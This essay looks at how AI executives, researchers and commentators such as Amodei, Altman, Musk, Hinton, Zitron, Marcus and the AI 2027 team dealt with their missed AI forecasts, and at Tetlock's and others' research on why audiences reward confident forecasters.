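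By then Amodei had made a more ambitious forecast. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, which would mean January 2027 at the latest. His own company had not yet reached 90 per cent, and software engineering includes the specification and design work that his 2025 forecast had left to people. The article also quoted Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who had merged dozens of changes in two days with Claude writing every line, and an OpenAI researcher who no longer wrote any code. Some engineers did work this way, but Anthropic's average four months later shows that they were not typical.

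### Anthropic's date for "powerful AI"

Anthropic has a much bigger prediction outstanding. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. According to the definition Taylor quotes, these systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and use every interface available to a person doing digital work. They could also reason on their own through tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and interface with the physical world.

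The forecast hasn't failed, because early 2027 is still to come, and parts of it look close to coming true. Anthropic reported in June that one of its models could manage software tasks that take a person twelve hours, and thought that tasks taking days might come within reach in 2026 and tasks taking weeks in 2027. But the forecast covers "most disciplines", not only software, and in June the company still saw large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. Anthropic also named no test for the forecast, so in the spring of 2027 it will probably be able to argue that the forecast came true or nearly did, and critics will be able to use the same evidence to argue that it didn't.

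Amodei's statements in September 2026 were urgent but gave no date. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him on the benefits of "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". He did not say what level is critical, or whether it is the same as powerful AI. In an interview covered in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he called the speed of progress a warning sign and said he hadn't appreciated how fast it would be. This is odd because his best-known dated forecast predicted faster progress than occurred, though he may have been referring to earlier years.

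None of this reaffirms or withdraws the 2027 date. Amodei could also cite a looser prediction. In another 2025 statement that Taylor collected, he said that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" was quite likely within two to three years, which extends into 2028. Greenblatt wrote in 2025 that he feared Anthropic would not admit it had been wrong about powerful AI, or would admit it late instead of revising the date during 2026.

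Revising its predicted date now would be expensive for Anthropic. In November 2026 the company was preparing to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $60 billion in total, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of an earlier version, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI would develop its own successors, and adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Buyers of the shares are paying largely for fast progress, so they should want to know whether the company still believes its prediction.

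### Altman on jobs

On 26 May 2026 Altman told a Commonwealth Bank conference in Sydney, by video link, that OpenAI had been "roughly right" on technology and "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications" (Commonwealth Bank, *‘We try to think out loud’*, 2026). He said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by now. He was "delighted to be wrong about this", and said his intuitions had been "just off" (Reuters, *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'*, 2026).

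This is closer to an acknowledgement than anything Amodei said about code. But Altman didn't say which prediction he was giving up, and his best-known public statements don't match it. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 he said that some kinds of work, such as customer support, would be "totally, totally gone", but he gave no date, so that claim had not failed by May 2026. In January 2025 he wrote on his blog that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. That prediction had a deadline, but he said only that it might happen, and it wasn't about layoffs.

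Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* reported that Altman had called himself wrong about AI wiping out entire categories of jobs. But he conceded only that fewer entry-level jobs had disappeared by then than he had expected, and he said of the wider danger that "it still may" happen. Since he attached no number or date to his original expectation, nobody can work out how wrong he was. His favorable assessment of his technology predictions doesn't establish how accurate they were either, because he chose which ones to judge and judged them himself.

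The timing made people suspicious. A week earlier, Reuters had reported that OpenAI was about to file confidentially for a share sale that could raise at least $60 billion and value the company at up to $1 trillion. Public opinion was also turning against AI. The Wall Street Journal's *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario* (2026) reported that technology executives had become more optimistic about jobs within about a month, and asked whether they were trying to win the public back. A company that hopes to sell shares and subscriptions to millions of people has good reason to avoid a reputation for eliminating their jobs. Altman's host was also among the companies that Reuters listed as replacing some jobs with AI.

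Someone with no shares to sell could also have shifted in the same direction as Altman after looking at the employment figures. The labour market had not collapsed, and Axios cites Stanford researchers who found that the rise in unemployment since 2023 was mostly in the sectors least exposed to AI. Software engineering vacancies on the job site Indeed rose more than 18 per cent in a year when vacancies overall fell. Meta had just laid off nearly 8,000 people, and several other technology companies had linked job cuts to AI, but Microsoft's former chief AI officer told Axios that AI was becoming a convenient explanation for any layoff.

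He also gave a reason from his own experience. He had let an AI system answer some of his messages, with a note that it was "Sam's AI", but went back to answering some himself because he found that people cared about dealing with a person. One chief executive's experience with his messages is weak evidence about the labour market. Still, it sounds like something that happened to him, and an adviser preparing statements for a share sale would probably have suggested a more persuasive reason.

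A coming share sale also does not force an executive to sound cheerful. In the week of the Sydney conference, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference that AI might well displace human labour on a very large scale. On 1 June, six days after Altman's talk, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for its own share sale. Altman told CNBC only that OpenAI would go public "when we think it makes sense", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

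Altman was probably sincere about what had happened to jobs, since the figures were public and mostly supported his account. His stronger claim, that no "jobs apocalypse" is coming, is a new forecast that suits his company, and he gave it no date either. He came closer to setting himself a test on productivity, saying he would be more concerned if people were still asking in a year's time, about May 2027, whether AI was producing measurable gains for businesses.

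### Did Amodei change his mind about jobs?

The *Journal* presented Amodei as part of the same shift, whereas Axios described him and Altman as leading opposite camps. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. A year later he said companies could use AI to do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or to do more with what they had, but "that requires creativity". In a June 2026 essay he wrote that he had not wanted to be a "prophet of doom" and had issued his warnings to give governments and businesses the best chance of adapting. He also wrote that "enduring job loss" was still possible.

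These are changes of tone and emphasis. Amodei talked more about the good outcomes, but he did not say that the danger had shrunk or that he had overestimated it. He also had no failed prediction to admit, because he had said only that AI "could" do this, and the longest period in his warning runs to 2030. So he did sound more optimistic, as the *Journal* reported, but he and Altman still disagreed, as Axios reported.

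His explanation in the essay will make the prediction hard to judge later, because even if the jobs don't disappear, he can say that people listened, much as Anne Ehrlich did about population growth. It would help if he said now what governments or companies would have to do for the warning to count as heeded.

### Musk's dates

Musk has been predicting dates for self-driving cars for more than a decade, and for AI beyond human level since at least 2020. The table pairs some of these predictions with the next date he gave for roughly the same milestone.

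| Musk's claim | When he made it | Deadline | Next deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | October 2016 | End of 2017 | August 2018 |
| More than a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road | April 2019 | End of 2020 | End of 2021, for full autonomy |
| Tesla's software will drive more safely than a person | January 2022 | End of 2022 | End of 2023 |
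| Tesla robotaxis will be available to about half the US population | July 2025 | End of 2025 | End of 2026, for "very widespread" service |
| AI will be vastly smarter than humans | July 2020 | July 2025 | End of 2025, for AI smarter than any one person |
| AI will be smarter than any single human | 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026, for superintelligence |
| Digital superintelligence will arrive | 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027, for AI smarter than any one person |

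Musk's first six deadlines passed without the event. The seventh falls at the end of this month, but he had already extended it by a year when he spoke at Davos in January 2026. Changing a date in advance is usually reasonable, but less so here because in 2025 he had said "next year for sure", exactly the words he used about the million robotaxis in 2019.

Musk has been more candid about his missed predictions than his reputation suggests. In February 2018 he told investors that Tesla could have managed the drive across America, but only with code written for that specific route, which would have proved little. In July 2021 he wrote that he hadn't expected self-driving to be so hard, although "the difficulty is obvious in retrospect". In 2023 he told investors he was "the boy who cried FSD" (FSD is Tesla's Full Self-Driving software).

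Yet these surprises have not made him less confident. Six months after his 2021 admission, Musk said he would be "shocked" if Tesla's software were not safer than a human driver within the year. On the 2023 call, after the joke about himself, he predicted that the software would be better than a human by December.

Tesla's software can steer, brake and change lanes on ordinary streets for long stretches, though the version sold to customers still requires an attentive driver. In June 2025 the company opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of cars and an employee in the passenger seat of each. By the end of that year, when half of Americans were supposed to have access, the service covered parts of Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. In January 2026 Tesla began running a few of the Austin cars with no employee on board. Musk was right that Tesla would carry paying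 passengers in self-driving cars, but his date was about five years too early and his number was too high by a factor of many thousands.

Musk's predictions are hard to defend as ambitious targets meant to get engineers moving, though they may have been that inside Tesla. He often made them to investors and customers, some of whom paid for the software years before it could do what he described and later sued. He also used the language of a forecast, such as "I feel very confident" and "for sure". The defence is weaker still for his claims about AI in general, since he doesn't control the research at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic and can hardly set their targets.

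### Which mistakes they admit

Altman and Amodei seem most willing to admit mistakes that don't harm them. Altman was delighted that AI had eliminated fewer jobs than he feared, and Amodei said he had underestimated the speed of a technology his company sells. When one of Amodei's forecasts overestimated that technology, he called it "absolutely true" and then narrowed it to many teams at one company. To his credit, Musk admits to overestimating his own product, but he tends to give a new date when he does, and headlines focus on that date.

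How well executives respond to a missed prediction has little to do with how accurate the prediction was. Amodei's prediction about code came closest to being right, at least for his own company. In October 2025 he could have accurately said that the share of code written by AI was about half, rising fast, and likely to reach 90 per cent the following year, which would still have been impressive. He will soon have other chances to give an accurate account, because his forecast about software engineering expires in January 2027 and Anthropic's date for powerful AI comes within months of that.

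## How have AI researchers and commentators responded to theirs?

Researchers and commentators have less power than executives to make their predictions come true, and usually have less money at stake. But many have built their reputations on one view of AI, which is awkward to keep when a prediction based on it fails. Geoffrey Hinton and the *AI 2027* team expected too much of the technology too soon, while Ed Zitron and Gary Marcus, when they have been wrong, have mostly expected too little.

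### Hinton and the radiologists

In the autumn of 2016, Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that radiologists were like the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

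An American doctor who ignored him and began specialist training that year would have finished in about 2021, when the first deadline passed, and would have had little trouble finding work. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American programmes were offering a record 1,208 radiology training places and that vacancy rates had never been higher. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 per cent more than in 2015.

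Hinton was closer to the truth about the machines. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, with results published in 2025, radiologists who used AI to screen mammograms found 29 per cent more cancers than those who screened in the usual way, and did 44 per cent less reading. But the AI was helping radiologists with one kind of image, and reading images is only part of their job. It took up 36 per cent of their time in a study Mousa cites.

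In May 2025 Hinton told Steve Lohr of the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a real acknowledgement, since he accepted two faults in a specific prediction. He had already suggested the narrower meaning in 2017, when he told the *New Yorker* that radiologists would move from perceptual work, which he thought a highly trained pigeon could probably do, to more cognitive work.

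The narrower claim doesn't support his advice, though. If radiologists were going to keep the cognitive part of the job, hospitals still had to train them. Telling hospitals to stop training radiologists made sense only if reading images was nearly the whole job, so his worst mistake was about hospitals, a subject he had no special expertise in. His looser ten-year deadline also passed this autumn, and radiologists are still at work.

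### Zitron and the models that stopped improving

Zitron came from public relations and now makes his living from a podcast and a newsletter with nearly 115,000 subscribers. In the summer of 2024 he wrote that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked", and that it "cannot do much more than it is currently doing", according to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026). He reasoned that hallucinations, the false statements that models make fluently, were already about as rare as they would get. Luu had pointed out the same year that a model could write fairly good code if a program made it retry until the code compiled and passed its tests. Developers therefore didn't have to eliminate a model's errors if the compiler or tests could catch them.

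The Argument found that, by almost every measure, AI improved much faster from 2024 to 2026 than in the previous two years. The price of GPT-4-level performance fell to about a thousandth of what it had been.

Zitron's claim about Google's Gemini chatbot was easier to check. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had told employees he wanted 500 million people to use it by the end of 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised by TipRanks. Zitron called this "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", and said that person was Pichai. Gemini had 450 million monthly users in July and more than 650 million by October, according to figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Luu reports that it had 750 million by the end of the year.

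Willison (2026) wondered whether these totals included people who only come across Gemini inside Gmail or Google Docs, which would make the totals less impressive. But according to Zhitong Finance's *Brain drain, models are left behind, and commercialization is under pressure!*, Pichai was referring to the app when he announced in 2026 that Gemini had passed a billion monthly users. Zitron had also accused Google of desperately putting AI into everything. One of Luu's readers noted that if that were true, Google could have reached almost any number it liked.

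Luu started his review after seeing a post that mocked Zitron's predictions. It was on a Reddit forum for people who want AI to advance faster, and Luu suspected that the poster might have picked the worst ones. So he asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions without telling it to favour hits or misses. He read or skimmed the posts it linked to and dropped predictions that ChatGPT had misread or that nobody could test.

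This is fairer than collecting famous blunders, but it isn't a random sample, because a chatbot will probably find the predictions people quote most. Luu says that he was short of sleep and that his review almost certainly contains errors. He later corrected a mistake about which OpenAI model Zitron had meant. The review is therefore good evidence that particular predictions failed, but weaker evidence of how often Zitron is wrong.

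Luu's tone is hostile. He calls Zitron's work "nonsense", suspects him of "playacting anger", and imagines him running for office or becoming a demagogue. Readers can ignore this and check the quotations against company accounts. In November 2024, for example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22 per cent in both 2024 and 2025.

Luu rejected one accusation as unfair. The Reddit post said Zitron had predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the original and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. It raised the money, including $122 billion announced in March 2026. Luu still didn't credit Zitron with a correct prediction, because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other.

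### "He's just early"

Luu also read the long forum discussions of Zitron's work to see how his supporters responded to his failed predictions. Many said critics attacked his style and never his arguments, often in threads where somebody had already listed his errors. Others denied he had ever said models couldn't improve, though he had said so repeatedly in 2024 and 2025. A friend of Luu's noticed another group who said Zitron wasn't wrong, "he's just early".

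That can be reasonable to say about a financial crash, which may come later than expected. It makes no sense for a claim that models had stopped improving in 2024, because they did improve and later events can't change that.

Zitron's supporters offered other defences in a thread on the forum Hacker News, where the user simianwords had listed claims Zitron made in 2024. Zitron had written that AI video "won't get truly fixed just by waiting a year". One supporter said that by "fixed" Zitron meant "become a viable business that justifies the spend", which turns a claim about video quality into one about profits. Another said that nobody can time a bubble, so Zitron's predictions "aren't relevant". Tetlock's experts made a similar argument about political forecasting after their own forecasts had failed.

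Zitron doesn't seem to have answered Luu point by point, but he has discussed the same subjects. In a January 2026 interview, IT Brew's *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*, he said that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago", but allowed for "incremental improvements". By August, in *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, Zitron (2026) accepted that they could do "more" than before (the quotation marks are his). He conceded that one had been useful for installing a Minecraft add-on, although it then broke other things. When he imagined what AI might do in another year, his answer was "the same thing, I guess?"

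In November, Zitron (2026) went further in *Premium*, agreeing with AI's promoters that language models had become a dangerous tool for cybercriminals. He denied that this disproved his "greater thesis" that people have overstated what AI can do and what it will earn. That thesis may well be true, and plenty of executives have exaggerated. But in 2024 he said that AI could not do much more than it already did, and restating his thesis this way lets him keep his general view of the industry without mentioning that this prediction was wrong.

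Ed Zitron's financial predictions have been easier to check, because he once gave a date. Asked when the AI bubble would pop, he replied "No later than Q2 2026", according to Luu's review, excerpted in Tsai (2026), *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions*. He had also said that the coding company Cursor was dying and that even $10 billion was not a plausible price for it. The second quarter ended without a crash, and Cursor sold in 2026 for $60 billion. Zitron wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", but he stood by his prediction. Luu found fewer dated claims from him afterwards.

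In his November essay, Zitron wrote that the bubble was "yet to burst" but clearly would, and complained that anyone who calls a bubble early is told that being early is the same as being wrong. He is partly right, since people can know that prices are too high without knowing when they will fall, but he had claimed to know when, to within a quarter.

A crash could still prove him right about the finances. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) quotes Sam Altman as saying that "someone is going to lose a phenomenal amount of money" on AI. A sceptic could also build a serious case on an Epoch AI analysis, cited by The Argument, which found that OpenAI earned money from running GPT-5 but not enough to recover the cost of developing it before a newer model replaced it.

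The Argument complains that Zitron mostly doesn't address his failed predictions. In 2024 he argued that few companies were using AI. After many more had started paying for it, he began suggesting that the reported revenues were false. Of one accusation against OpenAI he wrote, "While I don't have proof, I would bet" on it. He kept the same conclusion even though his evidence had largely reversed in two years.

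### Marcus grades himself

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has long argued that neural networks alone will not produce reliable intelligence. He wants developers to combine them with older methods based on explicit rules and symbols, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. Unlike Zitron, he published a numbered list of predictions for 2025 and reviewed it at the end of the year.

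Marcus counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions as correct. He correctly noted that AGI had not arrived, despite what Elon Musk had said, that models still hallucinated, and that AI agents had not become reliable. But most of his predictions were that something would fail to happen or that a known problem would continue, so how impressive the score is depends on how likely these outcomes looked beforehand. Some of his verdicts were also vague. He wrote that the economics "look dubious" and that "many would agree" that building larger models brings diminishing returns, but many people would probably have agreed with the second claim in any year since 2022.

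His predictions for 2026 have had mixed results so far. He predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, which has held up for 2026. He also doubted that many people would publicly disagree, but Anthropic's official forecast at the time was for "powerful AI" by early 2027.

He was also right that AI would become an issue in the American midterm elections. A political group backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had raised $125 million by the start of the year, and in February Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that wants more regulation. He expected more work on neurosymbolic AI and on world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. In March, investors put about $1 billion into a world-model company founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, but a prediction that work will "escalate" was almost certain to come true. He dismissed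 domestic robots as "all demo and very little product" without saying how many sales would prove him wrong.

Marcus's boldest prediction was that people would remember 2025 as "the year of the peak bubble", when Wall Street began to lose confidence. In 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion, Cursor found a buyer at $60 billion, and Anthropic prepared to sell $60 billion in shares. Investors who had lost confidence would not have behaved like this. But Marcus had added that "valuations may go up before they fall", so he can count a rise as the last stage before the crash, and nobody can show that the prediction is wrong until he sets a deadline.

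He ended by predicting that his own predictions would do worse in 2026 than in 2025. Few forecasters warn their readers like this, and he deserves credit for it. But his reason was that the field had become more realistic and more open to the kind of new ideas he had been recommending, which gave him a flattering explanation in advance for any misses.

Marcus's general expectations have been less accurate than his list. At the end of 2025 he thought language models had reached diminishing returns, but within a year one had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. In April 2026 he argued that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, owed much of its success to the conventional rule-based programming around the model, and so supported the neurosymbolic approach. He may be partly right, since these tools rely on ordinary programs to run and check what the model writes. But almost every useful AI product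 includes some conventional code. If that makes a product neurosymbolic, Marcus can claim nearly any advance as evidence for his side, so he should say which kinds of success would count against it.

He has defended older claims in a similar way. Critics have brought up the title of his March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, ever since it was published. He replied two years later that deep learning still faced the same fundamental challenges. That was accurate, and it was a good answer to people who said the problems he had described were solved, but a poor one to anyone who had taken "a wall" to mean that progress would slow down.

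Some of Marcus's replies are not about forecasts. Transformer reports that Alfredo Canziani, a professor at Marcus's university, complained online about an unnamed "clown who has never trained a neural net". Marcus assumed Canziani meant him, called the remark "defamatory and demonstrably false", and threatened to sue.

### *AI 2027* and its title

Marcus had also called *AI 2027* a "work of fiction", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. *AI 2027* was a fictional scenario, but it included real forecasts. In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that events were moving somewhat slower than in the scenario. "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published," he added, and they were now "a bit longer still". An OpenAI employee known as Roon replied "bro what", and Transformer put the exchange first in its list of the year's worst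 and funniest takes.

Kokotajlo was telling the truth, since the team had named 2027 as the most likely year and its medians were later. But the team also chose the title, and most people who heard of the scenario learned little beyond that. When forecasters put a year in the title, readers can reasonably take it as the forecast.

In *AI Bubble 2027*, Zitron called the team cowards who "can't even commit to a prediction". This is nearly the opposite of the truth, since they had made enough numerical predictions to grade themselves in early 2026, and some of the results were unflattering.

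| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual rate of revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario on each numerical prediction, and put the overall pace at about 65 per cent. The simple average of the 15 estimates was 75 per cent and the median was 84. The team preferred the lower figure because 7 of the predictions were about computing power, which it considered less important than what AI could do. It also pointed out an error in a graph it had published with the scenario. Progress on the length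 of coding tasks AI could complete matched the forecast the team had meant to show, but was only 66 per cent as fast as the graph showed.

The team was easier on its qualitative predictions and judged most of them to be on pace. It admitted that some had already come true when the scenario appeared. One reader complained that the team had graded a prediction about companies "frequently" updating their models but had never defined "frequently."

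By mid-2026 the team had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 per cent, partly because AI progress had sped up and partly because the team had dropped some older predictions from the calculation. These included the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, which had gone badly, and some computing forecasts, which had mostly gone well, so the new figure isn't directly comparable with the old one. The team acknowledged that China had not merged its AI companies into a national project, as the scenario had imagined it would by then. Its largest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI. It wondered whether it had chosen a poor measure, and it may have, but forecasters seldom raise that doubt about measures on which they did well.

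The forecasters also kept revising their dates. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by a company that had worked on the original forecasts, tracks their predicted dates for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers can, but faster and more cheaply. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. In April both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, because the length of coding task that AI could manage was doubling every four months instead of the five and a half they had assumed, and because the latest coding agents had impressed them. FutureSearch, which had been the most cautious of the group, moved from 2032 to 2031.

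FutureSearch also described an "unnerving number of parallels" between the scenario and the news. In one striking parallel, training AI to write code also makes it a good hacker in the scenario, and Anthropic later reported the same about its Mythos model. Another parallel is much looser. AI companies in the scenario sideline employees who worry about safety, and FutureSearch compared this to the Pentagon blacklisting an entire company, Anthropic, in a dispute over how the military could use its models. A long enough story will resemble the news somewhere, and FutureSearch concedes that it can't measure how many of the details were right.

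### When is it honest to keep revising?

Forecasters have to change their dates when the evidence changes, and some dates move even without news, so a forecast that moves later, then earlier, then perhaps later again isn't necessarily an attempt to avoid being marked wrong. The forecaster in the earlier example gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 and has a median in the middle of 2030. If 2027 passes without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the remaining 80 per cent must be rescaled to 100. The combined probability for 2028 to 2030 then rises from 35 per cent to 35 out of 80, or about 44 per cent. That is still below half, so the forecaster can honestly move the median to 2031 or later.

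Revisions become suspicious when people can guess their direction in advance. If Kokotajlo had expected in January to move his date earlier in April, he should have moved it in January. A forecaster who uses evidence well will therefore be surprised in both directions over the years. The *AI 2027* authors moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, and said what had changed their minds each time. Musk's dates for self-driving cars have moved later again and again, and anyone who had noticed the pattern could have corrected for it better than he did. (Two changes of direction are not much of a record, of course, and the *AI 2027* team could still fall into a pattern of its own.)

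A revised forecast replaces the old one as a guide to the future, but the old one should also stay on the record. Otherwise, someone who changes a date every three months will be graded only on the latest forecast, which will always be too recent to have been proved wrong. The team's medians from April 2025 are still public, so people will be able to judge them in 2028 whatever the team believes by then.

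The team made a less noticeable change in mid-2026, when it said its forecasts now assumed AI would develop as fast as technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow development, a late arrival will no longer count as a straightforward miss. The team announced this condition in advance and admitted it had been unclear about it before, which Tetlock's experts mostly failed to do. However, applying the condition to the forecasts it made in 2025 would be reinterpreting them. Even for the new forecasts, someone will have to work out how much of any delay the slowdown caused, and the team will have an obvious interest in the answer.

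### Doubters who changed their minds

Some people who doubted AI have openly changed their minds. Donald Knuth, one of the most admired figures in computer science, put twenty questions to ChatGPT in 2023 and decided to leave that sort of research to others. In February 2026 he published a short paper called *Claude's Cycles*, which begins "Shock! Shock!" He had spent several weeks on a problem about dividing the links of a network into three loops, each passing through every point once. Claude had just found a solution for networks of odd size, and Knuth supplied the proof. He wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about "generative AI".

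Knuth had never given a date by which AI would fail at such things, so he had no missed prediction to admit. He could also check the answer himself, which must have made it easier to change his mind. People who argue about whether AI is useful or worth its cost rarely see such decisive evidence.

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that matched the best few of 2025, at a cost similar to that of human experts. He gave odds of three to one, which implied he was about 75 per cent sure. In February 2026, with almost four years left, he wrote that he expected to lose.

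## Why do audiences reward confident forecasters?

Elon Musk and Ed Zitron have kept large audiences after their predictions failed, as political experts did long before them. Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years scoring experts' predictions and found that experts who explained the world with one big idea forecast worse than their colleagues but got more media attention.

### Fame and accuracy

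In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock report that some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions for the project. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains how a typical question worked. An expert divided ten points among three outcomes, for example that a government would lose strength at the next election, keep what it had or gain more. (Begley, in *Why pundits get things wrong*, puts the total at 82,361 predictions, about three times as many, presumably because that figure counts each outcome separately.)

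Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is how well someone separates events that will happen from those that won't. A forecaster who always quotes the historical average can be perfectly calibrated and still tell listeners very little. The average expert barely beat giving each outcome one chance in three, and did slightly worse than simple formulas that predicted more of the same.

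Style of thinking made a difference to the scores, but doctorates, experience and access to secret information made almost none. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms, calling thinkers who know one big thing hedgehogs and those who know many things foxes. Hedgehogs were far more likely to call an event certain or impossible, and tended to say "moreover" where foxes said "however". Foxes scored better on both measures. Collins reports that when events went against their forecasts, foxes changed their minds 59 per cent as much as probability theory required, and hedgehogs only 19 per cent.

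Hedgehogs got more attention. In *Expert political judgment* (2006), Tetlock reports that experts who weighed one argument against another were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match) and less prominent (0.28). CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) called fame the "one consistent differentiator" among the experts, but a correlation of 0.28 means that thinking style accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in prominence, so many careful experts could still be on television and many hedgehogs obscure.

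Tetlock thinks overconfident experts attract reporters because they are more quotable, and that they may also seek reporters out. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says that an expert who wants a lot of media attention shouldn't be diffident. In *The problem with punditry*, he concludes that his results favour sceptics who doubt that newspapers weed out pundits with bad records, and who think the media care less about reasoned debate than about catering to popular prejudices.

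The economist Bryan Caplan objects, in Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock*, that Tetlock deliberately left out questions experts would have found too easy. This is a fair complaint about the average expert's score, but a much weaker defense of the hedgehogs, because the foxes weren't asked the easy questions either.

John Cochrane, another economist, made a more interesting defence in a reply to Gardner and Tetlock. He argued that hedgehogs are better at saying what would happen *if* a government did something, because that requires a firm understanding of a few principles. His example was Milton Friedman, who correctly said in 1968 that continued inflation would not bring unemployment down and would end in stagflation. But Cochrane chose Friedman knowing he had been right, whereas a listener in 1968 would have had to pick him out from everyone else with one big idea. Cochrane also praised Friedman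 for not issuing quarterly inflation forecasts. So his defence applies to an AI commentator who explains how the technology works, but not really to one who keeps predicting dates.

### When listeners punish a confident mistake

Tetlock's correlations can't show that audiences like confidence for its own sake, since confident experts may also be wittier or better connected. Psychologists have tried to isolate the effect of confidence by varying only how sure a speaker seems.

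Cameron Anderson and colleagues reported in 2012 that overconfident people gain status because others treat them as though they were competent. Such people speak first, dominate the conversation and defer to almost no one. In 2013, Jessica Kennedy, Anderson and Don Moore tested whether overconfident people lose status when the group finds out, by giving participants in three studies clear information about how well each person had done at a task. The overconfident people still had no less status than people who had judged themselves accurately, according to *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019).

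Other experiments had found the opposite. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and three colleagues gave 48 students one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted being unsure, and in half the versions got a time wrong by an hour and a half. Jarrett (2007) reports in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* that students believed the confident witness more than the uncertain one when there was no error, and less when there was one. An uncertain witness who made the mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made none.

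Tenney's team then asked 103 people to judge two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. Participants found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had misremembered what they were doing earlier that day. They then preferred the uncertain one. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from further experiments in 2008 that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they get evidence about how well the two match.

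An obvious worry is that jurors in a psychology experiment are simply given this evidence. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) made it harder to get. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, then heard from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and could revise their guesses. They earned lottery tickets for accuracy. A confident adviser claimed to be about 95 per cent sure on average and a cautious one about 30 per cent, and each was either right all five times or wrong all five times.

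In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of those five photographs. When the advice was wrong, they rated confident advisers' credibility at an average of 2.23 out of 5, and cautious advisers' at 2.84. When the advice was right, confident advisers scored higher, at 4.00 compared with 3.67. But the evidence against the wrong advisers was unusually clear. An adviser whose claims of 95 per cent confidence were honest would miss five times in a row only about once in three million tries, and hardly any public forecaster has a record that clear.

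The second study varied how easily its 377 participants could find out whether the adviser had been right. The table shows how far they moved from their own guess towards the adviser's, where 0 means they ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it completely.

| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Cautious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Available for one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
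| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When information was free, the difference between confident and cautious advisers could have been due to chance, and people mostly followed whichever advisers had been right. They followed the confident advisers almost completely when they had no information, whether or not those advisers had been right.

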